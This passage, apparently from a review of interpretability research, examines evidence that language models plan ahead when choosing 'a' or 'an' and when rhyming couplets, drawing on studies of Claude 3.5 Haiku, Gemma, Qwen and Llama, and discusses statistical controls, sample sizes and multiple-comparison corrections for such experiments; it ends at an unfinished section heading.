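Transcoders are also imperfect copies. If part of the representation of "accountant" is in the error term, setting the known features to zero leaves that part in place, and the intervention will underestimate how much the noun matters. In the subtraction task, the researchers found fewer features for larger numbers than for 1, and they couldn't tell whether the model lacks the others or the transcoders miss them. A failed intervention is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one, for much the same reason that a missing article effect doesn't show that readers failed to predict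 the noun.

Most of these experiments record only whether one expected word became more or less likely. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a stricter check for a different question, how models link verbs to their subjects. It swaps one noun for another in the text and records how the surprisal of every next word changes. It then makes the corresponding change inside the model and calculates the Spearman correlation between the two sets of surprisal changes. A value near 1 means the intervention affects the model's predictions in much the same way as changing the noun in the text.

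The same check would work for the a/an task. A researcher could replace the description "handles financial records" with "heals sick pets" and compare the effect with that of swapping the "accountant" features for the "vet" features. Changing the description should alter the probability of many continuations besides "a" and "an", so an intervention that only made "an" less likely would score poorly, even though it would look like a success in the experiments above.

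## Evidence from rhyming couplets: results that differ between models and methods

An article comes right before its noun, so a model that chooses "an" because of "accountant" only has to look two tokens ahead. Rhyming couplets can test for lookahead across most of a line, because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first. A model could write the second line without planning its ending and find a rhyme only at the last word, or it could represent a final word before it starts the line and choose the other words to fit.

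Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, often represents the final word of a line before writing the line. Other researchers have since looked for the same thing in open models, whose internal states anyone can study, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism" that is already present in models with 1 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models, as Maar and colleagues did, but conclude that even the largest model whose features they examined seldom plans far ahead.

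### Features for "rabbit" at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." To see where "rabbit" came from, they used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, each of which can contribute to the output of several layers.

Some of the most important features were active at the newline, the token for the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", although neither word had appeared in the text. The researchers had expected the model to improvise the rhyme at the end of the line.

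When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model often ended the line with "habit" and changed the words before it too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The original line involved backward planning over several words, since the "rabbit" features had helped to produce "like", which sets up a comparison with an animal.

They also tested whether the position of the change mattered. Working one token at a time, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. Only the change at the newline affected the final word.

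Finally, they injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. (They presumably counted each word separately, since 70% of 25 is not a whole number.) After "Boxes of books, a reader's delight," the model wrote "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit". The injected word often ruined the rhyme, as it does here, so the intervention did more than switch the model from one suitable rhyme to another. One of the successes they show ends with "a timid hare", which suggests that the "rabbit" feature represents the animal as well as the word.

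This is strong evidence that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme, because the planned words were not in the prompt, the change worked most of a line in advance, and the words in between adjusted to fit the new ending. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues published the position test for only one poem, and they found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have missed the relevant features. The 70% figure covers only the last word, and they don't report how often the rest of the line suited it. They present their examples as successes that prove a mechanism exists, and say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

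### Changing the rhyme at the end of the first line

Maar and colleagues wanted a test simple enough to run on many models. They chose ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "light", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines of couplets for each. They used 85 of each family's lines to calculate steering vectors from one family to another, by the same method as in their a/an experiment, and kept 20 for testing. They added a vector to the hidden state at a single layer and token, and had the model being tested write 50 second lines for each test line.

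After the line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. The main exceptions were models that rhymed poorly anyway.

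However, the word "wing" is already in the text, so a model that never looks ahead can still look back at it when choosing a rhyme at the end of its own line. Making the hidden state at "wing" resemble the one at "light" is a bit like editing the first line of the poem. The rhyme should change whether the model planned its ending or chose it only when it got there, so this result is ambiguous in the same way as a small N400 at "kite".

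Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models mostly look back at the first line to find a rhyme. When the 14-billion-parameter model continued "Fury burns where calm once stayed," with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid", it showed little sign of a plan at the start of its line. Later in the line, features that respond when a line of poetry is about to end became active. These made the model attend to the end of the first line and bring forward features for the sound of "stayed".

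The researchers tested this explanation by strengthening the near-end features early in the line. All but the smallest model then rhymed more than two words early, and sometimes kept on rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When the researchers suppressed the same features, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets that they normally rhymed correctly.

Hanna and Ameisen also changed the rhyme itself. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for its rhyme by −3 and those for a different rhyme by 7. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. Hanna and Ameisen compare this with the 14-billion-parameter model's normal success rate of about 60%. This comparison makes the intervention look slightly more effective than it was, because the 60% includes couplets the model failed to rhyme, while the intervention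 used only those it had rhymed correctly. They count the switch as forward planning, but it could also happen in a model that retrieves the rhyme from the first line only when it is about to write the last word.

### Whether the rest of the line leads to the rhyme

The words between the two rhymes give better evidence, because they should not lead toward a particular ending if the model is improvising. Maar and colleagues tested this by removing the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second. For instance, they gave the model only "And stood for years, enduring every" and checked whether it still wrote "trick" or another word with the same rhyme.

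The original rhyme came back more often than chance in every model. Lines written under steering also led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to their own rhymes. Maar and colleagues take this as evidence of successful backward planning.

The topic the two lines share could also explain the result. A first line that ends in "night" will often lead to a second line about darkness, which may well end in "light" even if rhyme has no influence on the model's output. Maar and colleagues estimated the chance rate from how often the other rhyme families appeared, which doesn't remove this effect. The steered lines are better evidence because their first lines ended with a different rhyme. But the steering vector came from lines that end in words like "night" and "light", so it might change the topic as well as the rhyme.

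The test also doesn't show how far ahead a model plans, since the model could settle on "trick" just before writing "every". Comparing the next-word probabilities with and without steering gives a better idea of this. In one couplet by Gemma3 27B, steering changed the most probable word after "Now", near the start of the line, from "it" to "all". That suggests an early influence, but not that "all" suits the new rhyme better.

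Hanna and Ameisen used a harder test. They took the second line a model had written under steering and the one it had written normally, and removed the last word of each. They then steered the model towards the new rhyme again and had it complete both lines. If the model had prepared for the new rhyme when it wrote the steered line, it should have completed that line with the new rhyme more often, but it did so about equally often for both. When the model completed the steered line without steering, it still used the original rhyme almost 60% of the time.

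The two tests may not conflict, because Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place. A model that can attend to "stayed" has such a strong clue to the rhyme that the words in between may make little difference. Maar and colleagues removed that clue, which makes a weak influence easier to detect. The second line could therefore contain some information about its rhyme but have little effect on a model that can still attend to the first line.

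Hanna and Ameisen did find signs of planning over short phrases. In a minority of couplets, a feature that promotes a particular word was active before the model reached that word. For example, a feature for "night" was active before "in the night". When they strengthened these features while the models continued children's stories, the models wrote phrases such as "She saw a cat in the night" and "a recurring dream". Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the promoted word, made sense up to that point and had adapted to suit it. So the models may sometimes plan a few words ahead, rather than planning a whole line or improvising its last word.

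### Which open models use the newline

The newline is a better place to look for planning than the last word of the first line, because the newline has no sound of its own and any information about the rhyme there must have come from elsewhere. Steering at the newline had a strong effect in only two of the model sizes Maar and colleagues tested, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, in both their base and assistant versions.

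Further evidence came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits hidden states into features much as a transcoder does for MLPs. One feature in Gemma2 9B was active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the newline after a first line with that rhyme. It was not active on the newline after the second line, when the couplet was complete. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was not active on the newline in this way, and steering at the newline didn't work in that model either.

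In *Where's the Plan?*, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict a model's final word and tested them on 200 more. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, probes at the newline clearly did better than probes at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, the advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 points at 27 billion. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the advantage could have been zero.

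They then used activation patching. In one test, the first line ended with "fright", and they replaced a hidden state with one from the same line ending with "fear". A successful patch made the model finish with "and hoped that someone would appear". They tested five such pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each.

Patching the newline at a single layer produced the new rhyme 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B (95% interval 48% to 78%). Patching it at every layer produced the new rhyme 67% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but at most 7% of the time in each of the other 13 models. In Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could read the rhyme at the newline, but replacing everything there changed the rhyme in only 2% of samples. Patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in 75% of samples.

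Gemma-3-27B seems to pass the rhyme from the last word of the first line to the newline that follows it. Patching the last word changes the rhyme only up to about layer 30, and patching the newline changes it only after that. Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads, the units that bring in information from earlier positions. When they replaced only what these heads carried from the last word to the newline, the rhyme changed in 57% of samples.

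Maar and colleagues found that Gemma3 27B could still rhyme and plan well when they stopped later words from attending to the newline. It failed only when they also blocked attention to the last word of the first line. The model may normally get the rhyme from the newline and use the earlier word only when attention to the newline is blocked.

These results don't show that Gemma-3-27B plans a particular word, as Haiku seems to. The newline might contain only a copy of the sound at the end of the first line, for later use. Ma and Rui's prompts also included the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the model could not adapt those words to the new rhyme.

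Maar and colleagues ran a small test of steering between individual words, "night" and "light". These words rhyme, so a copied sound could not explain a switch between them. Steering at the newline changed the probability of one of the words by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may develop in larger models. But this result comes from one test line, with vectors calculated from a handful of others, and those lines may have differed in topic as well as in the word they suggested.

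### An attempted replication that moved to a different token

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the position test on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Jacopin uses "prolepsis" to mean early commitment to an output. The paper's first version, from April, described the result as an independent replication of the Haiku finding.

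The prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before their last word. One ended "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "out" and injected one for "around" at each token in turn. In Gemma, the probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 at every position except the last, where it jumped to 0.457. The graph has a single sharp peak and looks very much like the one for Haiku.

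In Haiku, the effect peaked at the newline, most of a line before the rhyme. In Gemma, it peaked at the final token of the prompt, where the model was about to write the rhyming word anyway, so raising the probability of "around" there needs no planning. In July 2026, Jacopin added a correction saying that the replication confirms that the effect is limited to one position, but not which position, and that the newline has no causal effect in these models.

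A longer paper, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), followed in September and covered four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and six sets of transcoders. The strongest effect was again at or next to the final token. Random features also tended to affect the output most there, though their effect was much smaller. The peak therefore partly shows where any change most easily affects the next word.

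Jacopin then injected features at the newline and let the models write the whole line. In the strongest condition, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme didn't change. When Lindsey and colleagues injected "green" at the newline in Haiku, the model instead put the word at the end of the line, writing "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

The difference may come from how the researchers found their features. Lindsey and colleagues traced back from the rhyme Haiku had written to the features that contributed to it. Jacopin searched for features that directly promote particular words, so it isn't surprising that those features made the models write the words immediately. If a model represented its plan in other features, this search could miss them.

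The last experiment avoids this problem by not using features. Jacopin replaced the newline's entire hidden state, at every layer, with the one from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The experiment could have detected an effect of about 1.4%, so it is good evidence that the newline contributes very little to the rhyme in these models. Jacopin describes this as limiting where the Haiku result applies rather than refuting it, which seems right because Haiku was not tested.

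### Where the results conflict

The table compares the main interventions. "New rhyme" means the line ended with any word from the rhyme family the researchers targeted.

| Study | Models | Method | Position changed | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Injecting features | Newline | Line ends with the injected word | 70% of cases, 25 poems |
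| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1–32 billion parameters | Steering vectors | Last word of line one | New rhyme | Close to the normal rhyming rate in most models |
| Maar and colleagues | Same models | Steering vectors | Newline | New rhyme | Strong only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6–14 billion | Suppressing and strengthening features | End of line one | New rhyme | About 40% at 8 and 14 billion |
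| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6–70 billion | Patching one layer | Newline | New rhyme | 63% in Gemma-3-27B, little effect elsewhere |
| Jacopin, April | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Suppressing and injecting features | Each token in turn | Probability of the injected word | Peak at the final token; at least 0.1 in 6–9% of tests |
| Jacopin, September | 4 open models, 0.6–2.6 billion | Patching all layers | Newline | New rhyme | 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without patching |

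Much of the apparent conflict is about what counts as planning. Maar and colleagues say that every model plans, partly because changing the last word of the first line changes the rhyme. Ma and Rui get the same kind of result in most of their models but describe those models as relying on the rhyme word throughout. Most open models don't plan if planning requires rhyme information to move to a new position, but nearly any model that can rhyme does if the information only has to affect a later word.

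Another disagreement arises because the studies intervened at different positions in the text. In the first version of the April paper, Jacopin said that planning could be observed only with transcoders, because six other methods had failed to change the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B. One of these methods used average differences between hidden states, much like the steering vectors of Maar and colleagues. But Jacopin added the difference just before the rhyming word, while Maar and colleagues added theirs at the end of the first line. The July correction limits the claim to the six methods tested.

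Model size explains only some of the differences between results. No study found a substantial effect at the newline in models with fewer than 9 billion parameters, so Jacopin's negative result agrees with the others. At 9 billion and above, the effect appears in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B but not in Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. This may be partly because Gemma tokenizes a comma and the line break after it separately, while Qwen and Llama combine them into one token. But the smaller Gemma-3 models also keep them separate and show no effect, so tokenization can't be the whole explanation.

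Differences in how the studies set and reported intervention strength make the numbers harder to compare. Hanna and Ameisen chose their multipliers by hand, Maar and colleagues used the same one for every model, and Lindsey and colleagues gave no strength for the rhyme experiment. In Jacopin's September tests, the best strength ranged from 1 to 25. In one model, replacing a single injected feature changed the effect from a 3.5-fold increase in probability to a 33,860-fold one. We can therefore conclude very little from a failure with one feature at one strength.

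Similar-looking percentages can also measure different things. A table in Jacopin's April paper lists "steering success" as 70% for Haiku, 52.2% for Gemma and 77.7% for Llama. The Haiku figure is the share of cases in which the line ended with the injected word. The other two are the probabilities of the injected word in single tests that worked especially well. The injected word reached a probability of 10% in fewer than a tenth of all the tests.

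It is still unclear whether the words in the middle of Qwen-3's couplets prepare for the rhyme to a useful degree. The two groups that examined this used different tests and different couplets. Running both tests on the same couplets would show how much of their disagreement comes from whether the first line is in the model's context. Removing the first line from Hanna and Ameisen's steered couplets would be an easy first step.

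The dispute about human readers had similar causes. The two sides used different measures, time windows and sentences, yet their recordings turned out to be compatible. Most of the couplet results are compatible too, but there is no simple way to compare results from changing a rhyme in Gemma with results from injecting a word in Haiku.

### Repeating an experiment and extending it

The nine-laboratory a/an experiment was a direct replication that used nearly the same sentences and similar readers, so its result was direct evidence against the original one. A test of Gemma does not replicate a test of Haiku in this sense. The two models differ in training and internal structure, so one could plan its rhymes even if the other does not.

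Rerunning an experiment on the same model with the same prompts and settings should give nearly the same output. This can catch programming errors but adds no information about other poems. Testing the model on new poems shows whether the result depended on the examples the first researchers chose, so it is closer to repeating a reading study with new readers and sentences.

An additional experiment by Ma and Rui is the closest the couplet studies come to a direct replication. Ma and Rui used their own couplets but applied the steering method of Maar and colleagues, with the same multiplier of 1.5, to two of the same models. Steering at the newline produced the new rhyme 85 to 95% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, across layers 30 to 40, but hardly ever in Qwen3-32B. The original study had found the same difference. The effect in Gemma-3-27B is therefore the best-supported newline result in any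 open model, though it is less striking than the one in Haiku.

The other studies are extensions, which test whether a finding holds more widely. Their failures show that the mechanism in Haiku isn't general to language models, since most of the open models tested can change their rhyme without any substantial contribution from the newline. They don't show that Lindsey and colleagues were wrong about Haiku.

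Outsiders can't settle whether the Haiku result is reliable. Anthropic published interactive diagrams of the features behind its examples, so readers can check how the researchers labelled and grouped them. But readers can't trace a new poem, try a different intervention strength, or examine the poems in which the researchers found no planned word. Maar and colleagues therefore say that nobody can independently reproduce the finding. The a/an effect was easier to check in one respect, because any laboratory could recruit its own readers, whereas only Anthropic has access to Haiku's internals.

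Researchers could partly check the claim of backward planning using only the text that Haiku writes. They could take its couplets, remove the first line and the last word, and test whether another model fills in a word that rhymes with the missing line. To reduce the influence of topic, they could compare couplets whose first lines have nearly the same meaning but end with different sounds. If the other model produced the rhyme more often than chance, the earlier words in Haiku's second lines would help predict the rhyme. This would support the claim, but it could not show that features at the newline were responsible.

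## Sample sizes, controls and error rates in tests of models

The a/an replication needed nine laboratories to collect usable recordings from 334 readers. Anyone with a suitable computer can run an open model on 334 prompts in a few minutes, and fatigue and eye blinks don't affect the data. But a researcher can still test too few sentences, search too many layers, or leave out the control that would have explained the result.

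### Which claim needs which sample

Running a model again on the same prompt shows nothing about other prompts. What has to vary depends on the claim.

| Claim | What has to vary |
|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B writes "an" in most of these 105 sentences | Nothing |
| It usually writes "an" when the coming noun takes "an" | Nouns and their descriptions |
| It does so however the sentence is worded | Sentence templates |
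| Models with this design and training data do so | Training runs with different random starting parameters |
| Language models in general do so | Model families |

Few researchers can train the same large model several times, because each run is expensive. Patching the newline changes the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B but not in Gemma-3-12B. With one training run of each, we can't tell whether size made the difference or whether a second run of the 12B model might have behaved like the 27B model. Models in the same family share much of their design and training, so the 14 models in *Where's the Plan?* are not 14 independent tests of a claim about all language models.

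### How precise is a recall of 0.8?

The a/an test by Hanna and Ameisen includes 22 professions that take "an". Suppose a model's recall on these is 0.8. If we treat the professions as a random sample, the usual approximate 95% interval for a proportion *p* measured on *n* items is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For 22 items this gives 0.8 ± 0.17, or 0.63 to 0.97. Adding the 83 concrete nouns that take "an" brings the total to 105 and narrows the interval to 0.8 ± 0.08, or 0.72 to 0.88. The formula works badly for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1. The Wilson interval, which Nicole Ma and Nick Rui use in *Where's the Plan?*, is safer. It gives 0.59 to 0.92 for 22 items and 0.71 to 0.87 for 105.

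With the professions alone, a model with a true recall of 0.65 and another with a true recall of 0.9 could easily both score 0.8. Comparing two models on the same items is more precise if the researcher looks at the items on which they disagree. Suppose one model gets ten more items right than the other. If the models disagreed on only ten items, all in the first model's favor, the p-value is 0.002. If they disagreed on 50 items and split them 30 to 20, it is about 0.2.

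A paired analysis requires saving the result for each item. Ma and Rui compared probes at the newline with probes at the next position on the same couplets, but did not store which couplets each probe got right, so their intervals for the difference are wider than necessary. With item-level results, some of the smaller models whose intervals included zero might have shown a clear advantage at the newline.

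The interval also accounts only for chance in which items are in the test, so it doesn't cover errors caused by the prompt. The completed example that Hanna and Ameisen put before each sentence usually contains "a", because most of their items take "a". If that makes the model more likely to write "a" again, the measured recall of "an" will be too low. They could check this by running every item with several different examples, half containing "a" and half containing "an".

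### Twenty answers to one prompt

Ma and Rui's 63% success rate for patching the newline in Gemma-3-27B comes from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each. If all 100 samples were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 53% to 72%. But the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%, so samples from the same pair resemble each other and the interval should be wider.

They dealt with this with a cluster bootstrap, which draws five pairs at random from the original five, allowing repeats, and calculates their average success rate. Repeating this 10,000 times and taking the middle 95% of the averages gave the wider interval of 48% to 78%. Even that is probably too narrow, because five pairs are a poor guide to how much pairs differ in general. A standard small-sample correction would widen it to roughly 39% to 87%. The main finding still holds, since the rate in most other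 models was close to zero.

Using few prompts is a bigger problem when the result is null. Patching the newline in Gemma-3-12B did not produce the new rhyme in any of 100 samples from five couplets. The bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 0%, because resampling five zeros can only give zero. Treating the 100 samples as independent gives an upper limit of 4%. But if the newline determines the rhyme in some couplets and has no effect in others, the sample size is five, and zero out of five is compatible with the newline determining the rhyme in up to 43% of couplets.

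A method can also miss information that is present. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained probes to predict later tokens in their artificial grammar, but the probes clearly beat random guessing only for the next token. Their mutual information measure had found information about tokens much further ahead. They attribute this to the probes working poorly with so many input numbers. If they had run only the probes, they might have concluded that the model represented nothing beyond the next token.

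### Circuits that change with the prompts

The circuits, or networks of connections, that researchers trace inside a model can also change with the prompts. To see how stable they are, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, bootstrapped the prompts for three common tasks to make 100 datasets for each. They found a circuit from every dataset, using GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and measured how much the circuits overlapped:

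overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one of them

The average overlap was 0.561, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their connections. The overlap was higher for newly generated datasets (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799), though the paraphrasing test left out one of the three tasks. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under bootstrapping is above 0.8.

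The choice of analysis could matter even more. In a task where the model has to name a later year than the one in the prompt, two versions of the same method found circuits with 10 and 28 connections, only three of which were in both. Yet the two circuits reproduced the full model's answers about equally well, differing from them in 20% and 19% of cases. So a circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour may not be the only one that does.

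*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) studied the effect of wording by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them, so a circuit averaged over all the prompts might describe neither group well. The paper also presents a method that makes circuits more stable when the prompts are resampled, but a better method can't produce a single circuit for all the prompts if the model handles different templates differently.

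Hanna and Ameisen traced their a/an circuits by another method, one prompt at a time, so these figures don't apply directly to their work. The lesson about templates probably does apply, because the profession sentences they quote all begin with "Someone who". A useful test would be to check whether the same accounting features promote "an" after "To check the company's books, the owner hired".

### Searching 400 places for an effect

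In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some of them seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake with BERT, an early language model, after replacing all its parameters with random numbers. Some of the model's hidden states still correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive or negative.

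Researchers looking for a planned word have a similar problem, since they seldom know in advance where it would be. If they test 40 layers at 10 positions, they run 400 tests. If there is no effect anywhere, the expected number of false positives at the 5% level is

400 × 0.05 = 20

About half of these chance results would be in the direction the researchers hoped for. They would also tend to cluster in neighboring layers. Each layer adds to the hidden state from the layer before, so a chance result at layer 20 will often appear at layers 19 and 21 too. The researchers might then see a band of layers in which the model seems to plan.

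Choosing the best layer also inflates its score. Suppose a probe guesses at random among four equally common animals in 120 stories. Its accuracy at any one layer will be around 25%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If the layers were independent, the best of 40 would average about 34%. (The similarity between neighbouring layers would make the real figure somewhat lower.)

The simplest solution is to split the prompts into two sets, search the first for the best layer and position, and test only that combination on the second. This leaves one test with a 5% chance of a false positive, and the search no longer inflates the estimate. The second set should contain different nouns or rhymes, because a reworded prompt about the same noun could reproduce the same chance result. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of how models decide whether to act, uses a version that needs less data.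 It splits the data repeatedly and chooses the layer each time without using the part that provides the final score.

Another solution is to keep all 400 tests but require stronger evidence from each. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.000125 and keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses in tests of models' preferences, is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

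*p*ᵢ ≤ 0.05 × *i* / 400

Here *i* is the p-value's place in the order, so the tenth smallest must be at most 0.00125. If it is, the researchers accept that result and all those with smaller p-values. On average, no more than about 5% of the results they accept will be false positives. This works well for mapping where an effect appears, since the map is still useful with a few wrong entries.

A permutation test can account for the similarity between layers. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) examines how a model represents people's demographic identity by patching each of 32 layers on 240 items. To estimate how large the best layer's effect could be by chance, it repeatedly reverses the signs of randomly chosen effects, using the same reversals at every layer, and records the largest result each time. It also accounts for the 240 items coming from only 12 pairs. Without these corrections,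 the study would have reported three wrong locations.

The count should include choices other than the layer and position. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) found that four attention heads that mattered for a task were all among the 38 heads, out of 192, that scored highest on a measure of text copying. The probability of this by chance is 0.0013. Allowing for three possible measures and three possible cut-offs raised the probability to 0.0133, which was still significant.

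### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe learns from its training examples, so its accuracy may partly reflect what it learned from them rather than what the model encodes. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from a language model's hidden states, and then compared this with a control task. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. The language model can't have learned these tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

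| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The larger probe is hardly any better on the real tags, but it memorises the random tags almost as well as it learns the real ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about the hidden states. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so memorising each word's tag is the best strategy.

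Random labels don't help much with the animal stories. Each story appears only once, so memorising its label doesn't help with new stories, and the probe would fail the control whether or not it relied on the topic. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) suggests a better control. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer, which happens more often for earlier positions. The study therefore shuffles the real labels only among hidden states at the same position, so a probe that detects only the position does no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

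With the animal stories, a researcher could shuffle the animal labels only among stories with the same setting, so the forest stories would keep the same mix of foxes and owls. A probe that detects only the forest should do equally well on the real and shuffled labels. If a probe does better on the real labels, the hidden states contain something more specific about the story.

That could still be a word in the prompt, such as "den", so researchers also need a text-only baseline. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a simple one, which represents each prompt by how often each word occurs, giving rare words more weight, and trains the same kind of classifier on these numbers as on the hidden states.

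Simple baselines can be hard to beat. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to identify what a user's request would require a model to do. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 94% of the time, but a classifier that only counted words reached 83%. The gap was wider on 220 requests with misleading wording, where the probes scored 60% and the word-count classifier 39%. A similarly demanding test of lookahead would use stories that seem to call for a duck but lead the model to write "fox".

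The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe predicted which physics questions would expose a model's reliance on shortcuts. Its performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of word counts, but only 0.033 higher than that of a measure of the model's own uncertainty, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.141. A study of lookahead could include a similar baseline that predicts the later word from the model's next-token probabilities. This would show how much of a probe's success at predicting "York" comes from the model being about to write "New".

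For comparison, Ma and Rui also trained probes on general text to predict the token eight places ahead, which is the average distance from the newline to the rhyming word in their couplets. These probes did no better than a baseline based on how common each token is. So probes can't read just any word at that distance, though a rhyme is also much easier to predict from the prompt than an ordinary word.

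### Untrained networks as a control

An untrained network has the same structure as the real model but random parameters, so it can't have learned to plan. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes training the same probe on many such networks and calculating

*p* = (1 + number of untrained networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of untrained networks)

Twenty untrained networks are enough to get a p-value just below 0.05. The study used 100 and first tested whether probes on BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the untrained networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the untrained networks.

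This happens because random layers scramble the input without erasing it, so a probe can still learn that "terrible" goes with bad reviews. *SAEBench* (2025) found a similar pattern, with probes scoring 94% on a trained model and 84% on an untrained one. In a test of lookahead, an untrained model would show how much a probe can learn from the words of a story alone. But a higher score on the trained model would not be enough to show lookahead, since that model could represent the topic better without having chosen an animal.

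Untrained networks can also contain features that look meaningful. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models before and after randomising their parameters. They had another language model describe each feature and tested whether the description identified the words that activated it. The scores were often similar for trained and random models. But features in the random models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, even in late layers, whereas those in the trained models became less tied to single tokens.

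*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on a real language model while keeping part of each autoencoder random or close to its random starting values. The features of these restricted autoencoders were almost as easy to describe as those of fully trained ones (0.87 against 0.90), and the restricted autoencoders were slightly better at changing specific facts in the model's output (0.73 against 0.72). The researchers also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, although they reproduced 71% of the variation in the data.

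A feature with a sensible label such as "accountant" may not be a unit the model itself uses, even if changing it has the expected effect. This matters less for the a/an result. If suppressing the feature makes "an" less likely and comparable changes don't, the model depends on something in that part of its hidden state, even if the feature isn't such a unit. Repeating the intervention with partly random transcoders would show how much the result depends on the learned features.

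Interventions also need controls for disruption. Ma and Rui patched in the hidden state of a word with a different rhyme. As controls, they replaced the last word's state with zeros or with a state from an unrelated sentence about sunny weather. For one pair of prompts, the rhyme patch produced the new rhyme up to 96% of the time in Gemma-3-27B and 90% in Qwen3-32B, while the controls almost never did. The weather sentence is a stronger control than changing random features because its hidden state is one the model could produce in ordinary use.

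### Exploring first and testing afterwards

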